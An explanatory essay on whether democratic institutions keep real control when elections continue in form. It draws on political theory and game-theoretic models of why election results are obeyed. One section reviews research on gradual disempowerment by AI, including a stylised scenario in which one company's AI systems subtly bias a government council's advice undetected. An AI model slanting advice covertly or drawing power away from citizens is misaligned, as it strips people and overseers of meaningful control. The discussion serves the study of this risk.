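# Whether Human Institutions Can Keep Control When Voting and Other Formal Procedures Persist

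## What does it mean for elections to continue while control is lost?

Democratic government rests on procedures, such as elections, votes in parliament and review by courts, that let citizens choose, check and remove those who govern them. These procedures matter largely because the state changes course when enough people vote for a change. Writers since Aristotle have noticed that the procedures can continue after they stop having this effect. Since 2025, several researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that advanced AI could bring this about, leaving most or all people without control over their governments even though elections go on as before.

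A hypothetical republic holds elections every four years. Anyone may stand, newspapers print what they like, and officials count the ballots honestly while every party watches. Over twenty years the government has changed hands three times. One winning party promised to halve the tax on wages, another to put the police under local councils, and another to leave a military alliance. Each formed a cabinet and tried to keep its promise, but failed because the ministry returned the draft law in a form nobody could apply, the state's lenders objected, or the generals did. All three policies are the same as they were twenty years ago, and nobody has broken a law.

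Voters in a contented country may re-elect the same programme for decades, so unchanged policy alone would not show that something is wrong. In the invented republic, however, voters chose change three times, and their governments could not make it despite having every legal right to do so.

### Four situations under one complaint

People say that "democracy is dead" about very different things. Sometimes a ruler abolishes elections, as when a junta suspends the constitution or a president cancels the next vote, and citizens can name the day they lost their say. Sometimes the vote takes place but those in power falsify it, by inventing the count or locking up the candidate who would have won. Together these failures are common. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview of the problem by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries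 without free and fair elections, and a little over two billion live in electoral democracies.

A third complaint concerns honest elections with bad results. Voters elect a party that promises a war or a reckless tax cut, the party delivers, and a few years later many of its supporters wish it had not. Voters still have control here, because the policy exists as a result of their votes, and at the next election they can remove the government and often undo the policy. Most broken promises are not a loss of control either. A party that could have cut the tax but chose not to was still using a power that voters gave it and can give to someone else.

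Elections in the invented republic are honest, but they no longer decide anything important, so handing office to someone else makes no difference. This section covers only that situation. It is the hardest of the four to detect, because every public sign of democracy is still in place and control is not lost on any particular day.

### Form and substance

The form of control is the set of legal procedures through which the people govern on paper. The substance, or meaningful control, is people's actual ability to use their institutions to change what the state does, in the direction they choose, and to reverse those changes. An election that changed government policy at random would fail this test because nobody would have chosen the direction. A vote that could never be reversed would also fail, because it would give control only to the people who voted that day. Philosophers have proposed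 stricter tests, but this rough definition is enough to distinguish the invented republic from a working one.

Aristotle drew the distinction in *Politics* in the fourth century BC. He wrote that a constitution may lean toward democracy in law while those who administer it do so in the spirit of an oligarchy (government by the rich and noble few). A people's habits may also make an undemocratic constitution work democratically. He thought the mismatch was most common after a revolution, when the victors hold power but leave the old laws in force, content at first with small encroachments on their opponents. If law and practice can differ in either direction, a country's laws are weak evidence of who governs it.

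In a 2003 book, the political sociologist Colin Crouch called the modern version "post-democracy". He told Carrigan (2013), in *Five minutes with Colin Crouch*, that he modelled the word on "post-industrial". A post-industrial society still makes and uses industrial goods, but its energy has gone elsewhere. Similarly, a post-democratic society keeps and uses all its democratic institutions, but they become "a formal shell" and the initiative passes to a small political and economic elite. Crouch said that much of the western world was moving towards this condition, though he did not say that any country had reached it. He also said that many citizens could still make new demands and frustrate the plans of those who tried to manage them.

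Crouch (2020), in *Post-democracy after the crises*, gives an example from the European debt crisis. By his account, the European Commission, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and an informal group of large banks picked new prime ministers for Greece and Italy. Each country's parliament still had to vote, but it could only accept the chosen candidate or go without help. Crouch presents this as post-democracy at work, but calls his account over-simple because he has serious doubts about how democratic the previous governments were. The example is also much milder than the invented republic, since it concerns one emergency appointment in each country, and both countries went on to hold contested elections.

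The parliaments kept their de jure power, the power that laws and institutions assign, which in this case was the power to approve a government. The lenders had de facto power because both states badly needed their money. No institution assigns de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons, organisation or being needed. It is not sinister in itself, and ordinary people hold a good deal of it. A union that can stop the trains has some, and so does a population that can refuse to pay a tax. Elections stop giving voters control when those who hold de facto power can settle the matters that the law leaves to elected governments, and do so the same way whoever wins.

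### Is such a government legitimate?

A government can be legitimate in one sense and not in another. *Author's Response* (Fallon, 2020), an article about the United States Supreme Court, distinguishes moral, sociological and legal legitimacy. Moral legitimacy is the capacity of a government or court to change what citizens have a moral right or duty to do. A morally legitimate decision deserves respect even from those who think it mistaken. A regime has sociological legitimacy to the extent that people believe it deserves respect, whether or not they are right. Legal legitimacy depends mostly on legal criteria, which are partly independent of both morality and public opinion. Fallon gives the example of the Nazi regime, which may have had considerable sociological legitimacy in Germany in the 1930s but had no moral legitimacy.

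The invented republic can have two of the three kinds of legitimacy. It has legal legitimacy because its laws all went through the proper procedure. If its citizens still believe that they govern themselves, it also has sociological legitimacy, and their belief helps to hide the loss of control. Public trust in elections therefore doesn't show whether elections still work.

The moral legitimacy of a republic whose votes no longer affect decisions is open to argument. Fallon names democratic choice as one source of moral legitimacy, alongside just results and fair procedure in applying the law. Such a republic would lose the first but might keep the other two, if whoever really decided happened to decide well. Someone who cares only about results could then find little to object to. An objection would have to rest on the view that people are entitled to a say in how others govern them, or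 on the suspicion that good results will not last once nobody can insist on them.

Fallon's account also explains why regretting a decision differs from losing control. He argues that no political order is perfectly just and that citizens owe respect to legitimate decisions even when they deplore them. This gives a voter who loses an honest and effective election a reason to accept the result, but that reason is much weaker when the result decides nothing.

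### The claim about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the modern claim. It describes a slow loss of control that requires neither a plot nor a sudden jump in what AI can do. Most writing about AI catastrophe instead imagines a sudden event, such as a takeover by AI systems or an attack by people who misuse them. A shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

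The authors call people "disempowered" when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They distinguish two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps better off than before, but their influence shrinks. The authors compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and cultural life now flourish in some respects but who have little influence within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, or lose basic freedoms, in a society that may be very rich.

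Kulveit and colleagues' remarks about elections belong to the relative version, in which AI systems do much of the work of administration, security and justice. Crime may be lower, petty corruption rarer and public services better, but "Democratic processes might persist formally but become less meaningful." Politicians would still make the decisions in name, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards would remain but might struggle to exercise real control. People could hold sovereignty on paper and vote for what they prefer while "the high-level decisions are disconnected from citizens and even politicians".

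These sentences make claims of different strength. "Less meaningful" is a matter of degree, and many people would say it of their own country today, while "disconnected" describes the invented republic. Evidence that votes have lost some of their influence supports only the weaker claim. The paper makes a still stronger claim when it argues that the loss could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. It presents all of this as a risk and does not claim that any state has reached this point.

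Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, describes a more vivid version in an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026. Qureshi had objected that Americans would never let anyone take away voting rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that she did not expect the United States to roll back the vote. In her scenario, "there are still elections", but small groups within the parties pick the candidates. These groups rely more and more on biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates are people who approve of what those companies do. Nobody has a job. The candidates compete to offer the most generous state benefits, and voters are happy enough because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy, choose what it invests in and shape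 what people believe. When Qureshi asked whether democracy would have to collapse for the worst outcomes to happen, Hadshar answered that it would "in spirit, yes, although not necessarily in form".

Her sketch is a less clear example than the invented republic because biased systems screen the candidates before anyone votes, which brings the election closer to a rigged one. The oligarchs also influence what voters want, so people may sincerely choose what the oligarchs have led them to choose. Elsewhere in the interview she mentions Russia as a country with elections and no democratic government, but the Russian authorities have kept leading opponents off the ballot, which is a cruder method than any in her American story. Only her account of foreign policy and investment fits the subject exactly, because there a few people make the decisions without regard to the vote.

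Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours contains a fuller fiction, which it labels as stylised. The United States places all its AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex, holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI systems. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse if he goes ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The president has the legal power to act and nobody threatens him, but the council's systems all run on Apex's technology and are slanted in the company's favour too subtly for less advanced systems to detect. The profile also calls extreme concentration of power "far from guaranteed" and lists reasons why power might stay widely spread, including that AI may prove less capable than its developers expect and that voters, the press and civil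 society will fight to keep their power.

Hadshar and Kulveit's group differ on who ends up in control. Hadshar writes about power concentration, which her post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* describes as a small group of humans amassing huge unchecked power over everyone else. In her scenario people still govern, and others could in principle name them, bargain with them or overthrow them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that possibility but ask readers to consider another, in which a great deal of power in effect passes to AI systems at the expense of humans in general. Politicians in that scenario are no better placed than voters. The two futures might look the same to an ordinary citizen on election day, so someone who discovered that votes no longer mattered would not know from that alone which one had happened.

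### What one would need to know

Both versions are hard to check. Kulveit and colleagues concede that for many of the systems they discuss, nobody has an outside reference point for measuring how well the system answers to people. The claim therefore needs a standard for telling whether a policy survived an election because voters lacked the power to change it or because too few of them wanted to. It also needs a baseline. If votes steer policy only loosely in today's working democracies, the feared future differs from the present by degree, and the size of the drop in voters' influence matters more than what it is called.

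Even an honest vote count takes effect only if the defeated president, the army and the tax office obey it. AI can make elections ineffective while they continue only by weakening the reasons for that obedience, so we need to know what those reasons are. Some states may also have kept their formal procedures after power had moved elsewhere. In those cases, it matters how power moved and whether voters ever regained it by voting.

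Other questions have no close precedent. Does a government that does not need its citizens' work still have reason to listen to them? If officials and voters both take advice from AI systems, whose judgment do their decisions reflect? Would a few people end up in control, or would nobody? What could a country do to keep its votes binding while they still count?

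## What counts as meaningful control?

Some theorists hold that democratic control is only the ability of voters to dismiss a government without violence. On this most modest view of democracy, the invented republic may have lost very little, because its voters can do that. Other theorists ask for more, but they disagree about what.

### The minimal view

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the classic statement of the modest view in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He defined the democratic method as one in which individuals "acquire the power to decide by means of a competitive struggle" for votes. He rejected the usual picture, in which voters settle an issue and then choose representatives to carry out their decision, because he thought that most voters have no definite opinion on most issues and that politicians and interest groups manufacture many of the opinions they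 do have. In his view, voters produce a government and can vote it out, but in normal times they control their leaders in no other way.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), gives the best defence of such a thin idea. Every society has conflicts that discussion cannot resolve, so some people always have to live under decisions they dislike. He imagines a country that tosses a coin to decide whether its rulers stay. The rulers have no reason to please anyone, because good conduct does not improve their odds. Yet the losers may still keep the peace if they have a decent chance in the next toss and value office enough, because they then do better by waiting than by fighting. Voting improves on the coin toss because it also shows who would resist the government and over what, which Przeworski calls "flexing muscles".

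Przeworski (2024), in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, gives another reason not to require more than a free choice of government. People want democracy to bring justice, equality or dignity, but they disagree about what those require. The more such values a definition includes, the fewer countries qualify as democracies, and the losers of an honest vote can always say that the result violated one of those values. Under his own definition, a defeat is only temporary. Americans who thought the 2000 election was a disaster could look forward to 2004, and when that went even worse for them, to 2008. This minimalist definition still requires somewhat more than its name suggests, since people can't freely choose a government without civil rights, neutral election officials and a predictable legal system.

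The coin toss can prevent civil war even though, as Przeworski points out, it cuts every link between what people want and what rulers do. His argument is therefore a good defence of peace, but it doesn't show that people have control. It also assumes that office is worth waiting for. In *Professor Przeworski*, a later interview with Gultasli, he observed that some governments keep the "formal trappings of democracy" while they entrench themselves, but that such governments have lost elections in Poland and Hungary. Those defeats show that voters could still remove their rulers, but not whether the new rulers could then change anything.

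Schumpeter's definition of democracy is stricter than its reputation. He counted England as a democracy because the monarch, who legally appoints the cabinet, has to appoint the people parliament would choose. He excluded monarchies whose ministers really were the monarch's servants, even if the monarch was popular. So he looked past the legal form to who had the power to decide. In the invented republic, the winners take office without the power to decide the issues they campaigned on, so it does not meet Schumpeter's definition as he worded it. But his definition does not require that voters affect the decisions of a government that does have power.

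In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Ingham (2016) argues that Schumpeter gave up on popular rule too easily. For Ingham, the people control a policy area if any policy they collectively wanted there would become law. Because this depends on what would happen if they wanted a policy, they can have control even if they currently want nothing in particular. Schumpeter's indifferent voters might therefore still be in control.

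### Who sets the agenda?

Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, set a higher standard in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Citizens need adequate and equal chances to raise questions and argue for answers. Their votes must count equally at the decisive stage, and they need a fair opportunity to learn which option serves their interests. Nearly all adults must belong to the citizen body. Citizens must also have final control of the agenda, which means that they alone decide which matters go to a democratic decision. An assembly with equal votes and excellent information would still fail this last criterion if someone else limited its agenda to street lighting.

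Citizens can have final control without deciding everything themselves. Dahl distinguished delegating authority, which people can reverse, from alienating it, which they cannot. The law only partly shows which has happened, because a parliament may keep the right to take back a power from an agency long after losing the staff, records or will to use that right. Whether the power is still only delegated depends on what would happen if parliament tried to take it back.

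Dahl's interest in the agenda grew out of a debate about power. In 1957 he wrote that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get them to do something they would not otherwise do. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, he applied this approach by checking whose proposals prevailed in disputes over redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Different people won in different fields, which counted against the idea that a single elite ran the city.

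Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method detects only the disputes that take place, while powerful people can also keep a question from coming up. Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting. The professor then says nothing there, expecting that an objection would look disloyal and find no support, so a record of the meeting's votes would show no conflict.

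Steven Lukes added a third face of power in *Power* (1974). He argued that the most effective way to avoid a conflict is to shape what people want so that they never form the grievance. He drew on Matthew Crenson's research into air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary, where a single company dominated, waited until 1962, although the company had done little in public to prevent them. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the company's reputation for power. Lukes's idea is hard to apply because somebody has to say what the people of Gary would have wanted without that influence, and it is a large claim that an outsider knows their real interests better than they do. Still, counting who wins votes misses part of one side's power if that side has chosen the questions or shaped what the other wants.

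### Influence with a direction

In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Philip Pettit (2013) divides control into two parts, influence and direction. A man waving his arms in the middle of a crossroads influences the traffic, but a police officer in the same place controls it, because her signals produce a pattern she intends. To control the state, citizens likewise need an influence that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. By "acceptable" Pettit means that people are in fact disposed to accept the direction, at least those willing to live with others on equal terms.

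He also says the influence must be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". It is individualised if each citizen has an equal share in it. Majority voting alone does not ensure this, because the majority may outvote the same group again and again. An essay on Pettit from the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, calls such a group a "sticky minority". Influence is unconditioned if it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the government or of anyone else. It is efficacious if it is strong enough that people who lose can attribute a decision to bad luck rather than to a hostile will.

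Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, found that the institutions Pettit proposes can fall short of this ideal. Pettit expects public argument to produce norms that everyone accepts and that rule out some policies. But a policy can respect every shared norm and still be unacceptable to everyone, since each citizen may object to it on a principle that the others reject.

In Ingham's example, a government with two citizens chooses among policies x, y and z. Both citizens accept a norm of equal opportunity, which rules out z. The government prefers z to x and x to y, so it adopts x. The second citizen objects because she also believes in rewarding merit, which only y does. She then drops both norms and adopts a principle of John Rawls's that, in the example, permits only x. Because the citizens no longer share the norm of equal opportunity, nothing rules out z, and the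 government adopts it. Her decision to support x has led the government to replace it with a policy she never accepted. Ingham proves that Pettit's system always allows such perverse responses unless one citizen's views alone determine the policy. The example is artificial, but it shows that a citizen can change an outcome without controlling it.

### Two accounts from technology

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select their own targets. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and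 recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. Tracking resembles what Pettit calls direction. Tracing adds a requirement that political theorists state less often. A ministry where every official can say that another is responsible fails this condition, even if the ministry's decisions are sound.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on losing control to AI rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Whoever is in control must also be able to reset those goals and must have a working feedback loop, which senses the state of the world, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again. The loop needs enough capacity to handle obstacles, and its parts must not pursue conflicting goals.

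Elections can serve as the sensing part of such a loop. In the invented republic this part works perfectly, since voters set goals and the count registers them. The loop fails at the next step, because the ministry has conflicting goals and the government lacks the capacity to do without its lenders. Chin and colleagues stress that control comes in degrees and that one group can have it while another loses it. In their view, people can also lose control without an AI system gaining any, if the system merely disrupts the loop. But the definition doesn't specify who ought to be in control. A junta that reliably gets what it wants satisfies it, so Dahl's and Pettit's questions about equal shares remain necessary.

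AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, can also be confused with control. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who takes part, at which stages, and how their input influences the result. A system might suit people very well even if they had no say in it.

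### A working test

These accounts overlap enough to yield four questions about any particular area of policy.

1. Would a different vote have changed the outcome? This is Ingham's "what would happen if", and it covers the agenda too, because a matter that never reaches voters or their representatives cannot turn on a vote.
2. Would it have changed in the direction voters wanted? Pettit's crossroads and Ingham's two citizens show why this needs asking separately.
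3. Could voters know enough to choose? They need to know roughly what the options are, what has been done in their name and who did it, as Dahl's criterion of understanding and the tracing condition both require.
4. Could they undo it later? If they could not, they have alienated the decision, even if they made it freely.

A "different vote" here means a shift large enough to change the result, since a single ballot almost never does. Voters may have control in some areas and not others, for example over schools but not defence, and in most areas their control will be a matter of degree. Studies of whether policy follows votes have to infer the answer from comparisons, because nobody can rerun an election to see what would have happened.

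The test also has weaknesses. The question about direction has no clear answer when voters as a group want no single thing, for instance when one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z and a third prefers z to x. And because the questions treat voters as one body, a country can pass even if a persistent minority controls nothing.

### Hard cases

If a benevolent ruler keeps bread cheap because he likes cheap bread, people who want cheap bread are lucky, but they don't control the policy, since he would have done the same had they wanted the opposite. If he instead reads opinion polls every morning and does whatever they show, policy does depend on what people want, and on Ingham's bare definition they seem to control it. But their influence fails Pettit's requirement that it be unconditioned, because it lasts only as long as the ruler wishes to oblige them. If he tires of it, they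 can neither overrule nor replace him. The first question therefore needs a strict reading, under which the vote must change the outcome even when those in office would rather it did not.

Conversely, people may have control even if they never use their veto. Ingham describes an autocrat who can dismiss his central banker at will but takes no interest in monetary policy. The banker does as he thinks best, but he would obey at once if the autocrat formed a view. For Ingham, the autocrat still has control, as does a billionaire who buys a newspaper and leaves the editors alone. To deny this is to commit what Lukes called the exercise fallacy, the mistake of supposing that people have power only while they are using it. Ingham does, however, deny that an autocrat in a coma has control. Voters who stay quiet may likewise be in control, provided they can still decide what they want.

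It is hard to tell from outside whether an unused veto would still work. The British monarch can legally refuse assent to a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and few people think a refusal against ministers' advice would stand today. Whether a veto works depends on what other people would do if someone used it. If officials drop plans because they expect a veto, that is some evidence that it would work.

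An unelected body can still be under popular control. Pettit (2024) notes that the Greeks regarded Athens as a model democracy although it held hardly any elections and relied on lotteries. An independent central bank's unelected governors set interest rates whatever the voters think, so popular control depends on whether citizens have delegated the decision, and can take it back, or have alienated it. British voters have delegated it. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the government sets the inflation target and can take back control of monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, and parliament can repeal the act by an ordinary majority. Voters in the euro area have come much closer to alienating the decision, even though their governments entered into the arrangement lawfully and many of them still approve of it. The European Union's treaties forbid the European Central Bank to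 take instructions from governments, and changing the treaties requires every member state to agree. A majority in one country could therefore recover its monetary policy only by leaving the euro area, at great cost.

In the last and hardest case, voters get what they ask for, but the people they are supposed to control have taught them what to ask for. Ingham again imagines an autocrat, this time with a persuasive adviser. If the adviser can mislead him about how a policy will affect unemployment, the autocrat still controls the policy, which is why the adviser bothers to mislead him. But he may have lost control of unemployment, which is what he cared about. If the adviser could make him want anything, the adviser would be the real ruler. Ingham concludes that the people rule only if they control policy and nobody else controls what they want.

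Ingham doubts that political elites have that much power over voters. A survey experiment by John Bullock found that Republicans became more favourable to expanding Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, after reading a made-up report that their party supported it. Ingham thinks voters treat their party's position as a clue to whether a policy fits their own outlook. A party can exploit this a little, but if the Republican Party backed a huge expansion of welfare, its supporters would stop trusting the clue. Rival parties also pull voters in different directions, and each can gain by exposing the other's manipulation.

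Ingham's reassurance therefore depends on competition between persuaders. He accepts that elites would rule through the voters if all the major parties wanted the same thing and the public followed them on a wide range of issues, but he thinks a competitive system would prevent this. Lukes would be less confident, since the parties may share an assumption that none of them has any reason to attack. In such a country, a different vote would still change policy in the direction voters wanted, and they could reverse the change later. Only the question about knowledge would reveal the problem, and that question would be much harder to answer if every party, and every voter checking the parties' claims, relied on the same few AI systems.

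## Why does anyone obey an election result?

When we ask whether a different vote would have changed a policy, we assume that somebody carries out the result. A defeated president leaves office because she chooses to or because the guards stop taking her orders. The constitution cannot physically force her or the guards to do anything.

### Parchment barriers

James Madison, one of the main designers of the United States Constitution, argued in *Federalist 48* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays defending it, that it was not enough to define the powers of each branch of government precisely and then "trust to these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) quotes a letter to Thomas Jefferson from later that year, in which Madison complained that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated their bills of rights. Madison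 also predicted that if a rebellion frightened both the people and the government, no written rule would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment.

In *Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving officials selfish reasons to defend the boundaries between branches. Those who ran each branch would want to keep their power, so they would resist attempts by the other branches to take it. A large republic would also contain so many different interests that a single majority could seldom oppress everyone else. Levinson finds two gaps in this argument. Politicians usually gain more from passing their policies than from defending their branch, so members of Congress may be glad to let a president of their own party take over its powers. Madison also never explained why people who ignore a written right would respect a written rule about how to choose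 senators. Having courts enforce the rules leaves the same problem, because people would still need a reason to obey the courts.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume looked for the answer outside the law. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since force is always on the side of the governed. He concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion". Hume distinguished opinion of interest, the belief that the government is beneficial and that no alternative within reach would be better, from opinion of right, the belief that the ruler is entitled to rule. He regarded fear as secondary. A tyrant can physically harm few people by himself, so people fear him only because they expect others to obey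 him.

### Why a loser might leave

An election is self-enforcing if each side does better by obeying the result than by fighting it. Przeworski introduced the idea in 1991. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) restates it as a contest between a party of the rich and a party of the poor. Each party can keep competing in elections or try to seize power permanently, but a fight destroys part of what the winner would govern.

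Suppose the rich would win a fight seven times in ten, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the country's wealth. Fighting would give them, on average, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original wealth, so they accept elections only if they expect to win at least 56 per cent of them. The poor could expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from a fight, so they insist on winning at least 24 per cent. Elections can therefore last if the rich win between 56 and 76 per cent of them. If fighting destroyed nothing, the rich would have to win exactly 70 per cent, so election results can depart from the balance of force only because fighting destroys wealth.

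A simpler example, also with invented numbers, is a president who has just lost an election. She values a term in office at 100 and has a 0.4 chance of winning the next election. Because that election is years away, she counts it at 0.8 of its value, so leaving is worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32. If she refuses to leave, she has a 0.3 chance of keeping power long enough to make it worth 200, and the attempt leaves her worse off by 40 whether or not it succeeds. Refusing is therefore worth 0.3 × 200 − 40 = 20, which is less than 32, so she leaves.

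Her decision is close. She would stay if her chance of success rose above 0.36, or if leaving brought a punishment she counted as a loss of more than 12. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, recalls telling a Polish communist reformer that his party would lose a competitive election. The reformer answered that what mattered was "what we would lose". A leader who expects prison or exile has much less reason to leave than one who expects a few years in opposition. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a constitution lasts only if it lowers the stakes of politics, for powerful elites as well as ordinary citizens. The US Constitution failed to do this over slavery, but Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that the country's constitutional democracy was otherwise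 self-enforcing by about 1800.

Now suppose the defeated president acquires a force that reliably obeys her and that she can use with little loss to herself. Her chance of success rises to 0.7, and what she loses by fighting falls to 10. Fighting is now worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130, so she stays. Either change alone would have been enough to make her stay. She would stay even if she were certain to win the next election, because leaving would then be worth only 80.

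A vote count indicates who would win a fight only if people are about equally strong or equally well armed. Przeworski wrote in a 1999 essay that it stops doing so once war becomes professional and technical. Armies became professional long ago and many countries have kept their elections, so equal strength can't fully explain why people obey the results. Hume's point that professional soldiers also have opinions may be part of the explanation. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, adds that a leader has to convince supporters that he will reward them after he wins, which gives him a reason to accept checks that could bring him down. A leader whose force needed no such promises would not have that reason.

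### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

The president's original 0.3 chance of success depended on both weapons and how many people would resist her. Each person's decision to resist depends on what the others will do, because someone who protests alone risks jail and changes nothing, while someone in a crowd of a million is fairly safe.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, as Fearon describes it, two groups face a ruler who can violate the rights of either. Resistance is costly and works only if both groups resist, so the ruler can rob one group and leave the other alone. The spared group still has a reason to help if it believes that standing aside now means nobody will help it later. When both groups believe this, the ruler keeps to the rules and nobody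 has to rebel. But if each group expects the other to do nothing, doing nothing is the best choice for both. The same people with the same constitution can therefore live under a limited government or a despot, depending on what they expect of each other.

Citizens can unite against a government's violations without sharing the same values, but they have to recognise the same acts as violations, which is often hard. When police arrest an opposition leader, the government's supporters may see an ordinary fraud case. A written rule helps if it settles in advance which acts count as violations. In his letter to Jefferson, Madison thought that a bill of rights could do little against a majority, but that it could serve as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community" against officials who betrayed the majority.

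### Why use elections?

Fearon points out that none of this explains why anyone would want elections. If the threat of revolt can force a ruler to hold a vote, it could also force her to share the country's wealth directly. If the parties only want to take turns, they could toss a coin. He argues that elections give citizens information they need to act together.

In Fearon's model, a ruler divides a fixed sum among the citizens each year and keeps the rest. Each citizen sees only his own share, so a citizen who gets nothing cannot tell whether the ruler has cheated thousands of others too. Fearon proves that if small protests go unnoticed, the citizens of a peaceful country without elections end up with nothing. The ruler can safely cut any one person's share, because nobody would notice that person protesting alone. This is true of every citizen, so she cuts every share to zero.

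A regular election solves the problem in two ways. Everybody knows the date, so if the ruler cancels the vote, all citizens see it and know that the others have seen it too. If the vote goes ahead, the count combines what each of them knows about how she has treated them. Citizens need to be ready to rebel only if she cancels the election or loses and stays in office. If she believes they would, she either treats them well enough to win or leaves when she loses, and no rebellion takes place.

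Elections also prevent needless revolts. Citizens often cannot tell bad government from bad luck, so without elections they would sometimes have to overthrow an honest ruler to deter dishonest ones. An election lets them remove her peacefully instead. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) models a related benefit, in which citizens learn from the result how popular the incumbent is and so can better judge whether others would join a protest if she refused to leave office.

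The threat of revolt is weakest against gradual cheating. Fearon notes that elected rulers often undermine democracy in steps too small to set off a revolt. They charge one opponent with a crime, buy one television station or add votes in a few districts. When he wrote, he thought Vladimir Putin was doing this in Russia. Outside observers can make such violations easier to recognise. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a study of international election monitoring, found that protests after an election were more likely, and lasted longer, when observers had criticised the vote. This fits the theory, but observers presumably criticise the worst elections most, and those might have caused more protest anyway.

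### The vote as a promise

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used a similar threat to explain why elites gave poor people the vote. In their account, which Fearon summarises, the rich govern and the poor can organise a revolt only now and then. When the poor are strong, the rich could offer to pay higher taxes, but the poor have little reason to believe them because the rich can break the promise once the danger passes. If the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, they can enforce the promise only in that year, whereas with the vote they can set the tax every year. The rich grant the vote because they would lose more in a revolution. Britain's first Reform Act, for example, passed in 1832 after serious riots, although it left most working men without a vote.

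Fearon objects that the model explains the tax but not the elections, since a dictator with a middling income would choose the same rate. It is also unclear why the rich don't take the vote back in one of the nine quiet years. If people won the vote through de facto power, they can keep it after losing that power only if something else protects it, such as the cost of a coup or a general expectation that people would resist one. The rich may also leave the vote alone and spend their money on getting what they want in other ways.

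### Ignoring voters without cancelling an election

A president who could win a fight to stay in office may still leave peacefully. If refusing to leave would be worth 130 to her, and her successor knows it, the two can reach an understanding. She hands over the office, and he leaves alone her friends in the army, her allies' monopolies and any law she would fight to keep. As long as this is worth at least 130 to her, she has no reason to resist. The public sees a peaceful transfer of power, but the winner never tries to do what his voters most wanted. A similar fear of the generals could explain why the government of the invented republic never left its military alliance.

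Fearon's model gives rough minimums for what a ruler in office and her citizens must each receive. A ruler can take everything for one year and then lose power, so citizens have to leave her enough each year that she prefers to stay in office. If she values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, she must get at least a tenth of the total. Each citizen must also receive enough to make the arrangement worth defending. With 100 citizens and 1,000 to divide each year, citizens can get at most 9 each, and they will defend that only if each loses no more than 81 by protesting. If they would lose more, their threat to protest isn't credible and the ruler can keep everything. She may still hold elections, but they no longer affect what anyone receives.

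Real countries are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold. Some people will resist when others won't, and they can use milder methods than revolt, such as strikes and refusing to pay taxes. These methods hurt a government only if it needs the resisters' work and money. A cautious government would try small departures from what voters want and see what happens. Anything that makes resistance harder, riskier or less effective lets the government depart further from what voters want, on more issues, before cancelling an election becomes useful.

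### Habit and legality

Most defeated politicians in old democracies probably never make such calculations. They concede because the law requires it and refusing would be unthinkable, and their officials would not help them refuse. On this view, norms and habits hold without any threat behind them. Hume himself thought they were important. He believed that people feel they owe a government obedience simply because it is old, and that people who behave shamelessly for their party will make great sacrifices for a principle of right.

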